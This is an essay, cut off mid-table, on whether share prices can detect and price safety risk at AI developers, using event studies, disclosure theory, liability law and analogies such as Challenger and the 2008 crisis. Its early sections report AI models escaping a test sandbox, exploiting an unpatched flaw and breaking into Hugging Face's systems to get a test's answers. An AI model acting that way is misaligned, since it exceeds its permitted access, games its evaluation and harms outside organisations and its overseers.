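# Can financial markets detect and price safety risk at AI companies?

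## What it means for a market to price safety risk

A financial market prices a risk when traders pay less for an asset because of it. Buyers pay less for a house on a flood plain than for the same house on a hill, and the difference is the market's price for the flood risk. Safety risk at AI companies is the chance that a company's systems cause serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of control. Much of it is tail risk, the risk of a very large loss that is very unlikely in any one year. Most of the worry concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

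If poor safety practices lowered an AI developer's share price, its managers would have a reason to improve them, since they usually own a lot of its shares. More careful rivals could also raise money more cheaply. Regulators and customers, who cannot observe a developer's internal practices, could use its share price as a free public warning. If prices do not respond to safety practices, these benefits disappear, and a high share price may even reassure people who should be worried.

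Angelo Calvello, a columnist for Institutional Investor, argued after a run of security breaches in July 2026 that the risk is "currently unpriced". He wrote that pension funds and other large investors would never skip a credit check on a company whose bonds they buy, yet most have no equivalent check for an AI system that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. He offered no price data and inferred that the risk is unpriced from the lack of such checks. But investors could pay less for the shares without making a check, or make one and still get the discount badly wrong.

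### Detection, pricing and who bears the loss

Detecting a safety risk means learning that a safety claim is false, while pricing one means correctly valuing a risk that is already known. The July breaches, which Calvello recounts, involve both. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, two OpenAI models got out of a restricted test environment, used an unpatched flaw to reach the open internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations because a configuration error had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet. Two of the three organisations did not know about the breaches until Anthropic told them.

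An investor who believed in June that those environments were sealed was wrong and had no way of finding out. This was a failure of detection, and the companies' own safety staff also missed the problem until after the fact. Pricing begins once the news is out, when an investor has to guess how many customers will leave, what the lawsuits and new rules will cost, and how likely a worse repeat is. A market can do one of these well and the other badly. Traders who would mark a share down within minutes of hearing about a leaky test environment can't react if nobody tells them, and everyone may know that a model could assist a cyberattack without knowing whether that should take 1% or 20% off the developer's value.

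The Hugging Face break-in also shows how a harm divides into private and external loss. Private loss falls on the company and its investors, and here it consists of OpenAI's own repairs, legal costs and lost business. External loss falls on others, in this case through Hugging Face's clean-up and any damage to its users. Any compensation OpenAI pays them turns external loss into private loss. Without compensation, OpenAI's investors have no financial reason to count what happened to Hugging Face.

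Several kinds of investors and financial firms could act on safety information, with quite different motives. Shareholders bear the private loss first. A shareholder who learns early that a safety claim is false can sell, or press managers to fix the problem and vote against directors who refuse. But shareholders who publicise the problem lower the value of their own shares. Short sellers profit from finding and publicising problems, because they borrow shares and sell them, then buy them back for less if the price falls. However, they pay a fee for as long as they borrow, and their loss has no upper limit if the price keeps rising, so a short seller who correctly predicts a disaster three years early may well be bankrupt by the time it happens.

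Analysts, who research companies for investors, mostly stake their reputation rather than their own money, and if they work at a bank, the bank may lose a company's business when they criticise it. Insurers pay out when the insured harm occurs, so they lose money if they underestimate the risk. They can respond to the risk by charging more, refusing to cover AI, or requiring better controls before they provide cover. A liability policy pays for harm to third parties, so insurers take on some of the external loss once a court or a settlement has assigned it to the company. Lenders receive the same interest however well the company does and lose money only if it cannot repay. A scandal that costs shareholders a tenth of their money may therefore not affect lenders, but the risk of a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company should raise the interest rate they charge.

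### Which developers have a share price

Until the middle of 2026, American markets offered shareholders and short sellers only indirect exposure to AI. Most investors who wanted a stake in it bought shares in companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) noted in January that these companies' AI products are interwoven with their long-standing advertising, cloud and software businesses. Two large listings have since let investors trade AI more directly.

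| Developer | Shares in early December 2026 | What else moves the share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google, Gemini) | Listed | Search advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Listed | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| Microsoft | Listed | Business software, cloud computing |
| SpaceX (xAI, Grok) | On Nasdaq as SPCX since 12 June 2026 | Rockets, Starlink satellite internet, leasing out computing power |
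| Anthropic (Claude) | On Nasdaq as ANT since 19 November 2026 | Little besides its own models |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Private | No public share price |

SpaceX is on the list because it owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which it announced it had acquired in February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. At those proportions, a safety failure that destroyed a tenth of xAI's value would lower SpaceX's share price by 2%, a drop that is easy to miss among price moves caused by news about its rockets.

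The company's AI business has grown since then. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that third-quarter AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and passed Starlink's. But some of that revenue comes from leasing out computers, and a scandal over Grok might not reduce it.

Anthropic's stock is the closest thing on the list to a pure bet on one developer's models. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares to the public). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described a volatile first day.

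ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In a statement that Fortune quoted that month, the company said it might wait to list because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI developers were moving irresponsibly, and Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about apocalyptic futures than about present concerns. If Altman meant it, that is a problem for markets, because a developer that can choose when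 to list can stay off the exchange during the months when its safety is most in doubt. By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### What is missing when a developer is private

A private company has no daily market price. When the models broke into Hugging Face in July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares whose price could fall. OpenAI and a group of large investors agree on its valuation every few months, and outsiders learn the figure from leaks. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026), published on 2 November, relayed press reports that the company now wanted to raise at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Three days later, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) still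 gave the older terms of about $30 billion at more than $1.4 trillion.

Outsiders also don't know what the cut meant. EconoTimes attributed it to weak investor interest, and HedgeCo.Net noted that it followed a week of doubts about whether spending on data centres would pay off. Neither account mentions safety. Safety may still have influenced some investors, but nobody can tell from a single number that changed once in two months.

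Short selling is also close to impossible, because a short seller needs shares to borrow and a market to sell them in. Someone who discovered that one of OpenAI's safety claims was false could tell a journalist or a regulator, but to profit they would have to bet against a listed company that depends on OpenAI and hope that nothing else moved its price.

A listed American company must also publish its accounts every quarter. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 30 September, contains balance sheets, cash flows and management's discussion of results. OpenAI's draft filing with the regulator is confidential, so investors at large cannot read it. In the summer, PitchBook's analyst note *OpenAI* (2026) described a $1 trillion valuation for the company as achievable but "unprovable on disclosure". That valuation required sales of $29 billion a year at the multiple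 of revenue investors were then paying for OpenAI, or $49 billion at Anthropic's lower multiple. With that much doubt about ordinary revenue, a discount for safety would be very hard to detect.

A stock market listing solves only part of this problem. Public shareholders get votes and regular accounts, while an investor in a private fund learns what the manager chooses to pass on. But the accounts cover finances, and Calvello points out that there is no equivalent of an audited financial statement for how a model behaves under stress.

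### The event study

To find out whether a piece of news moved a share price, researchers use an event study, which measures the effect of the news by the abnormal returns around it. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return one would have expected given the market's movement. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* dates the first one to 1933 and describes a procedure that runs roughly like this:

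1. Choose an event and establish the exact day on which the public learned of it.
2. Take an earlier stretch of ordinary trading, the estimation window, and fit a straight line relating the share's daily returns to the market's. The slope, beta (β), is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The intercept, alpha (α), is the share's average drift on a day when the market is flat. Researchers have used windows of 90, 100 or 250 trading days, and often stop some days short of the event in case the news leaked.
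3. For each day around the event, calculate: abnormal return = actual return − α − β × market return.
4. Add up the results over the event window, which is often a day or two and sometimes as long as ten. The total is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Compare the total with the share's ordinary day-to-day scatter, to see whether chance could explain it.

A hypothetical developer is worth $500 billion, and its stock has an alpha of 0.02% and a beta of 1.5. On the day it admits to a serious safety failure, the market falls 1% and its stock falls 6.5%. The expected return was 0.02% − 1.5%, or −1.48%, so the abnormal return is −5.02%. The next day, the market rises 0.4% and the stock rises 1.12%. The expected return was 0.62%, so the abnormal return is +0.5%. The two abnormal returns add up to −4.52%, or a loss of about $22.6 billion.

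A two-day abnormal drop of 4.52% after a single failure is not conclusive. If the share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over two days is about 2.8%. The drop is only 1.6 times that, short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Researchers therefore prefer to pool many events. With 16 similar failures on separate dates, the standard deviation of the average would fall to about 0.7%, and an average drop of 4.52% would easily meet the threshold. However, frontier developers have not had 16 similar failures while publicly listed.

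Newly listed shares also lack the trading history this method needs. Anthropic had traded for 11 days by 4 December 2026 and will not fill a 90-day estimation window until about April 2027. Until then, researchers can use a cruder version that subtracts the market's return from the share's, which in the example would change the first day's figure from −5.02% to −5.5%.

An abnormal return reflects only the part of the news that traders did not expect. If a fine would cost a company 5% of its value and traders already think it 60% likely, the share price will have lost 3% before the announcement and will lose only the remaining 2% on the day. If they were certain of the fine, the price would not move at all. So when a share price does not move on news of a safety failure, an event study alone cannot show whether traders had already priced in the failure or do not care about it.

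The method also leaves out losses to other people that the company doesn't pay for. If the hypothetical developer's model does $10 billion of damage to others and the company expects to pay $1 billion of it, the share price should fall by 0.2%, a tenth of its usual daily variation. The gap between the total damage and shareholders' losses would be even wider in a catastrophe, because limited liability prevents shareholders from losing more than they invested.

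A price reflects what traders believed, which may be wrong or may be about something other than safety. *Event Studies* cites Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who found that the abnormal return on the day a takeover was announced had essentially no correlation with the value the deal later created. Most of the price movement reflected news about the buyer's existing business. The price reaction to a safety failure could mislead in the same way. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype more capable than anything OpenAI had released. Traders who learned of the break-in also learned about the prototype, so OpenAI's share price might have risen if the company had been listed that week.

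## Why prices might or might not contain safety information

Nobody knows everything about how safe an AI developer is. One engineer may know that a test environment leaks, while a customer has noticed an agent deleting files it shouldn't touch. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that market prices pool scattered knowledge like this. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. In the same way, if people who knew about the leak sold the developer's shares, the price would fall, even for buyers who had never heard of the leak.

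The economist Eugene Fama gave the idea its modern form in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes how competition produces this result. Traders who spot a sign of high future value that the price doesn't yet reflect keep buying until it does, and they sell when they spot a bad sign. This works only if new traders can enter the market fairly freely and information is cheap.

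Whether prices contain safety information depends heavily on which information the market can use. Fama distinguished three degrees of efficiency, which Econlib summarises. In a weak-form efficient market, nobody can predict returns from past prices. In a semistrong one, prices reflect all public information, and in a strong one they reflect private information too. A semistrong market would have priced July's break-in at Hugging Face correctly on the day OpenAI disclosed it, but its prices in June would not have reflected the weak test environment. Only strong-form efficiency would solve the detection problem, and the law impedes it. Hayek's argument relies on the person on the spot acting on what they know. At a listed developer that person is usually an employee, and US insider-trading law generally forbids employees to sell shares on the basis of a serious undisclosed problem.

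### Silence as bad news

Insiders would not need to trade if developers had a reason to publish the truth themselves. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argued that sellers often do. He imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can keep quiet. If he says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model passed a dangerous-capability test would publish the result, and investors would assume that a silent developer had failed.

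Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so he reveals everything that matters to them. Milgrom pointed out that this requires buyers to be able to check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

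Investors don't know which safety tests an AI developer has run, so they can't tell whether a silent developer failed a test or never ran it. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion if its model is safe and $60 billion if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. Whether or not the model is safe, there is an even chance that the developer has never run the relevant test. Developers that pass announce it. The silent ones have either failed or never tested, and two thirds of them are unsafe, so investors should value a silent developer at about $73 billion. A developer that knows it failed is overvalued by about $13 billion as long as it stays silent.

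Developers' safety claims are also hard to verify. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to the doctor's claim. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers reveal so little about their testing and governance that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to verify their safety claims.

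Grossman's solution for cases where quality is hard to verify is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a breakdown is easy to see. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI suppliers have made a similar promise, offering customers unlimited indemnities to keep sales up. But such a promise is worth no more than the company can pay, so it gives little information about the largest risks.

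Readers' limited time makes selective disclosure easier. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. Volunteers were less suspicious in the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), where one player knew a fact and could disclose it to another or withhold it. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Investors get very little feedback on tail risks, since a company can stay silent for years before anyone learns what it was hiding.

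### Who pays for the research

Investors could also investigate for themselves. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that prices can't contain everything such research would find. If they did, nobody could profit from paying for research, so nobody would do any, and the prices would have nothing to reflect.

In their model, the return on a share has a part that a trader can learn by paying a cost c and a part that nobody can learn. Some traders pay, while others just watch the price, which random changes in the supply of shares keep from being a perfect guide. Traders go on buying the information until those who have it do no better, after paying for it, than those who don't. At that point, the share of the learnable information that gets into the price, measured as a squared correlation, is

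informativeness = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a is the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If the two parts vary equally (n = 1) and a × c is 0.1, informativeness is 0.78. Doubling the cost cuts it to 0.51. Once a × c reaches about 0.35, nobody buys the information and the price contains none of it. The same happens at the original cost if n is only 0.2.

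Researching an AI company's safety is expensive and usually does little to help investors predict returns. An outsider needs specialist engineers and access to the company's systems, and some information can't be bought. In a normal year, revenue and competition move the share price far more than safety does, so an analyst with a limited budget would learn more from data-centre orders. But the developers are now so large that the potential reward is large too. A 1% error in the price of a $1 trillion company is worth $10 billion, and a trader who captured even a hundredth of that, or $100 million, could pay for a lot of testing.

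### Why informed traders may hold back

A fund that researches a developer and concludes that its shares are too expensive might not short them enough to correct the price, although it would in textbooks. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains that most people who know how to do arbitrage, meaning trading against a wrong price, use other people's money. Their clients can't judge the strategy, so they judge the manager by results. If an overpriced share becomes even more overpriced, the fund loses money and clients leave, just when the bet has become more attractive.

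They represent this with a simple rule. If a fund's investments turn each dollar into x dollars, the money it manages is multiplied by ax + 1 − a, where a measures how strongly clients react to past returns (it is unrelated to the a in the previous formula). If a is 2, a $100 million fund that loses 20% shrinks to $60 million, because it loses $20 million in the market and clients withdraw another $20 million. Managers who fear this make smaller bets from the start.

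Shleifer and Vishny assume that everyone learns the true value at a known date, which makes their traders' task easier. A bet on a safety disaster has no such date. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. A manager who had the odds right would then have spent the decade paying to borrow shares and explaining the losses to clients.

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that optimists may set a share's price if pessimists stay out of the market. Bart and Masse (1981), in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, summarise his argument as saying that the price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors. For example, if 100 investors can each afford a twentieth of a company's shares, the 20 most optimistic can buy the whole company. Without short selling, the price is the same whether the other 80 are mildly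 doubtful or expect a disaster.

The evidence for Miller's theory is disputed. If he is right, the shares that investors disagree about most should do badly later, as the optimists are disappointed. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2006) found in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* that these shares earned higher returns. Sensible buyers might also pay less when they know that pessimists can't trade. The theory seems to fit a private developer like OpenAI, which almost nobody can short, better than it fits a large listed company with plenty of shares to borrow.

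### How far a price should fall

If investors do learn of a danger and believe it, a standard valuation formula shows how much it should matter:

price = cash flow / (r − g + h)

Here cash flow is the money the company will make for its shareholders over the next year, r is the yearly return they require, and g is the yearly growth of the cash flow. The hazard rate h is the yearly probability of a disaster that wipes out the shareholders, given that it has not yet happened. h belongs next to r because shareholders receive each future year's cash flow only if the company survives until then.

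A developer with a cash flow of $45 billion, r − g of 4% and an annual hazard of 0.5% would be worth 45 / 0.045, or $1 trillion. If the hazard rose permanently to 1%, the value would fall by 10% to 45 / 0.05, or $900 billion. If the hazard rose to 1% for just one year, the value would fall by only about 0.5%, because shareholders would face the extra half-point risk of losing everything only once.

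| How long the hazard stays at 1% instead of 0.5% | Fall in the share price |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.5% |
| 5 years | 2.2% |
| 10 years | 3.9% |
| 20 years | 6.3% |
| Permanently | 10% |

Share prices could therefore respond strongly to safety news, but only if investors think the danger will last. A leaky test environment that engineers fix within a week should hardly matter. Evidence that managers routinely overrule their safety staff should matter much more, because habits like that are hard to change. Investors also have to believe the news. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that the hazard has permanently doubled, the price should fall by only 2%, which could easily be an ordinary day's movement for a volatile stock.

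The formula also shows why a high share price is poor evidence of safety. Suppose the developer skips some tests to release its models sooner, and this permanently raises both the hazard and the growth rate by half a percentage point. The two changes cancel out, so the price stays at $1 trillion. If growth instead rises by a full percentage point, the share price rises by 12.5% and the company is worth $1.125 trillion, even though investors have priced the extra danger correctly.

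### Losses that shareholders never pay

Because shareholders have limited liability, the hazard rate in the formula is the same whether a disaster only bankrupts the company or also kills a million people. If a firm worth $1.4 trillion (roughly the valuation OpenAI was seeking before it lowered its target) has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders' expected loss is 0.5% of $1.4 trillion, or $7 billion a year. Society's expected loss is 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion a year.

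A precaution that cost $10 billion a year and halved the risk would save society $25 billion a year but shareholders only $3.5 billion, so a board that considered only shareholders' interests would reject it. If the potential damage were $20 trillion, society's expected loss would double, while the shareholders' would not change.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay all the damages it owes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that any frontier developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. It cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. If a firm valued at $1.4 trillion could pay out its full value, it could cover Katrina's damage 11 times over, but less than a tenth of the pandemic's cost. It could actually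 pay far less, because most of its value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish in the disaster.

The law creates a similar gap in the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't limit how much damage an accident can do.

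Friedman proposes shared residual liability to increase the private share of the loss. If one firm caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. He modelled the scheme on the state guaranty funds that cover claims when an American insurer fails. If the firm in the example had rivals that could pay another $5 trillion between them, the industry's shareholders would bear up to $6.4 trillion of the $10 trillion, and their expected loss would rise from $7 billion to $32 billion a year.

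The scheme might also help detect safety risk. It would make rival developers lose money if a competitor's safety claim were false, and those developers employ some of the few people who can judge such claims. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, agree on outside audits and share safety tools.

One objection is moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when others will pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make a firm exhaust its own funds before anyone else contributes. He doubts that this is always wise, since bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or hand the firm's technology to a less careful owner. He suggests alternatives, including a fixed dollar threshold, with rivals' contributions treated as loans to the firm.

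His measure of riskiness looks like a bigger weakness. He suggests estimating it from inputs such as computing power, parameter count and AI revenue, which mostly measure a firm's size. A careful developer and a careless one of the same size would owe the same amount, so the formula would give neither a reason to become more careful. Friedman himself says the scheme depends on the underlying liability law, because if courts rarely hold the first firm liable, there is nothing for the others to share.

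### A bet that nobody can collect

Larger liability would not make prices reflect the risk of a catastrophe that ends markets. Grossman explains that people trade on information because they expect to profit from later prices. Someone who buys wheat because a shortage is coming gets paid when the shortage arrives. To benefit from betting on a catastrophe, a short seller would still need a working exchange on which to buy back the shares, a broker to pay out the profit, and something to spend it on.

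Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy civilisation in the coming year, and she shorts $1 million of a developer's shares. If civilisation survives, she has paid to borrow the shares and may have lost much more if their price rose. If it doesn't, she can't collect her winnings. Raising the probability to 50% makes the trade no better, because it only increases the chance that she can't collect.

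Existing shareholders who expect a catastrophe have little reason to sell either, because the government bonds they could buy instead would be worthless too. It would make more sense for them to save less and spend the money while they can, which might raise interest rates across the whole economy without affecting one developer's shares in particular. A developer's share price could therefore stay steady before the worst outcomes, even if every trader expected them. The 10% fall in the earlier example applies only to disasters that ruin the developer but leave the rest of the financial system intact. Short of catastrophe, fear of AI could even raise AI share prices, if people bought the shares as a hedge against losing their jobs to AI.

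### The case for repairing the market

Advocates of market governance, which uses financial incentives to steer companies' behavior, accept much of this criticism and treat it as a list of problems to fix. Tomei and colleagues describe unmeasured and unpriced AI risk as a market failure. They want insurers, auditors, large customers and investors to demand better safety practices, with standard disclosures so that they all have the same facts. They cite American commercial property, where insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone areas and owners responded with improvements such as new roofs.

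Standard disclosures would make research cheaper, which in Grossman and Stiglitz's model makes prices more informative. If every developer had to report on the same list of tests, silence about one of them would again look like bad news. An independent audit could make a developer's safety claims easier to verify. Tomei and colleagues also argue that many businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they can't assess the risks, so a developer that could prove its models were safe would benefit from doing so.

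AI developers' liability may already be broader than it looks. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. On this reasoning, a court could hold a developer to a voluntary safety standard that its competitors ignore. Kierans and colleagues also want developers to be liable for harm caused by people who misuse their models, much as nuclear operators are liable for sabotage that better security would have prevented.

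They cite research on the nuclear industry as evidence that outsiders reward good governance. In that research, insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly looked beyond whether an operator met the minimum rules, and thorough documentation could reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. But they also cite a study of Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, so the operators' paperwork would have reassured investors who read it.

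Investors also need a valuation method that can use better information. Tomei and colleagues suggest taking an investment's expected return and subtracting a penalty for its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary. This method barely accounts for tail risk. If the $1.4 trillion firm's value has a standard deviation of $700 billion in a normal year, adding an independent 0.5% chance of total loss raises it to only about $707 billion. The expected return falls by the shareholders' expected loss of $7 billion. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that harm to others, here the remaining $43 billion a year of expected damage, is left out unless someone explicitly adds it. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

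## How markets have priced other hidden tail risks

Theory gives reasons why share prices might reflect safety information and why they might miss it, so the record of other industries matters a lot. Investors in rocket makers, mortgages, hacked companies and hurricane insurance faced dangers they couldn't see directly. Prices sometimes reflected the danger before anything went wrong, but in other cases investors worked out only afterwards who would pay for the losses.

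### The Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, soon after launch, killing its seven astronauts. The shuttle had four main contractors, all publicly traded. Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Martin Marietta built the external fuel tank, Morton Thiokol built the booster rockets, and Lockheed managed ground support. The public did not know which part had failed, and the Financial Times predicted that NASA would need months to find out.

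*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs the day's trading. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. By 11:52, so many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The other three shares kept trading. They fell 5% to 8.5% within half an hour, but recovered more than half of that by the close. Thiokol reopened about 6% down and kept falling.

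| Contractor | Share of sales from NASA | Return that day | Size of the move in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morton Thiokol | 18.23% | −11.86% | 6.5 |
| Rockwell | 11.86% | −2.48% | 1.4 |
| Martin Marietta | 10.95% | −3.25% | 1.9 |
| Lockheed | 8.53% | −2.14% | 1.6 |

Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the O-ring seals in Thiokol's boosters lose resilience in the cold. In June, a presidential commission blamed Thiokol.

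The market also seems to have got the size of the loss about right. Thiokol's market value fell by $200 million that day. Maloney and Mulherin put the eventual cost at about the same: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in forgone profit on repairs, and $150 million in lost profit on a contract for which Thiokol stopped bidding. This match depends on the 10% profit margin assumed in the last two figures. At 5%, the total would be about $112 million.

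The writer James Surowiecki, commenting on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005), accepted that Thiokol may have fallen furthest partly because it depended most on the shuttle, but pointed out that it also made airbags, salt and chemicals. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that lost shuttle revenue would have justified a fall of about 4.5%, which leaves more than seven percentage points to attribute to blame. A separate study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that investors singled out Thiokol, though "within days" rather than minutes.

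None of this shows that investors expected the accident. Thiokol's shares did not slide before the launch, and analysts at the broker Kidder Peabody were bullish about the company the day before. Yet people inside NASA had worried about the seals since 1982. Thiokol had asked a meeting of outside engineers for help with them three months before the launch, and its own engineers recommended a delay shortly before the launch. Some of this information had left the company, but it didn't visibly affect the share price.

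However, a fully informed price might not have looked very different. Thiokol was worth about $1.7 billion. If traders had known about the seals and put the chance of disaster on this launch at 1 in 25, their expected loss would have been 4% of $200 million, or $8 million. A discount of that size for one launch would have been 0.5% of the company's value, too small for an event study to detect because the share's daily standard deviation was 1.86%.

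### Mortgage securities before 2008

The market for mortgage securities was much larger, and its product was financial risk. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and a senior tranche lost money only after defaults had wiped out the tranches below it. Senior tranches therefore seldom defaulted and received high credit ratings. But when they did default, it would be in a severe slump, when many borrowers fail to pay at once and investors are also losing money on their other investments.

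*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) argues that investors paid too much for securities that default mainly in severe slumps, because credit ratings measure how likely a default is but not the economic conditions in which it would happen. Suppose two bonds each lose 0.2% a year on average. If the first bond's defaults are unrelated to the economy, its fair credit spread (the yield above that of a safe government bond) is about 0.2%. If the second defaults only in slumps, when investors value each dollar three times as highly, its fair spread is about 0.6%. An investor who relies on the rating alone would accept 0.2% for both.

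Coval and colleagues tested this on corporate debt rather than mortgages, using tranches of the CDX, an index of contracts that insure against default by 125 American companies. The prices of options that pay out when the stock market crashes show how much investors will pay for a dollar in a crash. Coval and colleagues estimated how much each tranche would lose at every level of the stock market, then valued those losses using the option prices. From 2004 to 2007, an investor could have earned four to five times the spread of a top-rated tranche by taking similar risks in options. The gap remained when they assumed the market could not fall by more than 60% in five years, so it did not depend on guesses about an unprecedented collapse. They say the same logic applies to mortgage securities.

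Other economists dispute that the tranches were mispriced. *On the Relative Pricing of long Maturity S&P 500 Index Options* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang, 2010) presents a model that matches tranche spreads before and during the crisis. *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* (Seo and Wachter) also matches them, using a model in which the probability of economic disaster changes over time. It reports that the cost of insuring against economic catastrophe rose more than 100-fold between 2005 and September 2008.

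If these critics are right, the tranches were priced consistently with the rest of the market, but that doesn't mean the prices accurately reflected the danger. The 100-fold price rise over three years shows that investors in 2005 thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, or hardly thought about it. Either way, they demanded little compensation for the risk of the crash that followed.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether the people who made these securities expected a housing crash by examining their personal home purchases and sales. They searched public records for every home bought or sold by 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, most of them drawn from the attendance list of the industry's biggest conference in 2006. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not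 specialise in property. A manager who expected a crash had good reason to sell a second home, or at least not to buy one, regardless of what they were paid to say at work.

The managers instead bought more second homes and traded up to more expensive houses during the boom of 2004 to 2006, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups. Managers at firms whose shares later collapsed did particularly badly. The study is limited because some managers may have bet against housing in other ways, and their own home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime borrowers. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which people who issued these securities called them garbage. But most of the managers seem not to have expected a general fall in house prices.

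Engineers at Thiokol knew of the danger, but many of the best-placed insiders in housing apparently believed in the product, so the information failed to reach the price for a different reason. An efficient market can't use information that nobody has, and *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* disputes the claim that such a market would have predicted the crash. Investors who hope to learn about an AI developer's safety by watching what its staff do with their own money face the same difficulty, because employees who keep their shares may be as mistaken as everyone else.

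### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are the closest analogue to AI failures. A company's network can contain a serious flaw for years before anyone outside notices. After an attack, the company controls most of the information about what happened, and customers suffer much of the harm. Attacks are also common enough for researchers to pool hundreds of them.

*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Dewan and Ali, 2025), the largest of the event studies here, examined 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) started from 106,248 headlines over the same years, kept 167 incidents, and could apply every statistical correction to 126 of them. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version of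 that study and reached the same conclusion, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

Since 2023, US rules have required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Ostertág and Stanek studied 48 of these reports in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*.

| Study | Incidents | Period measured | Average return | Ordinary test statistic | Corrected test statistic |
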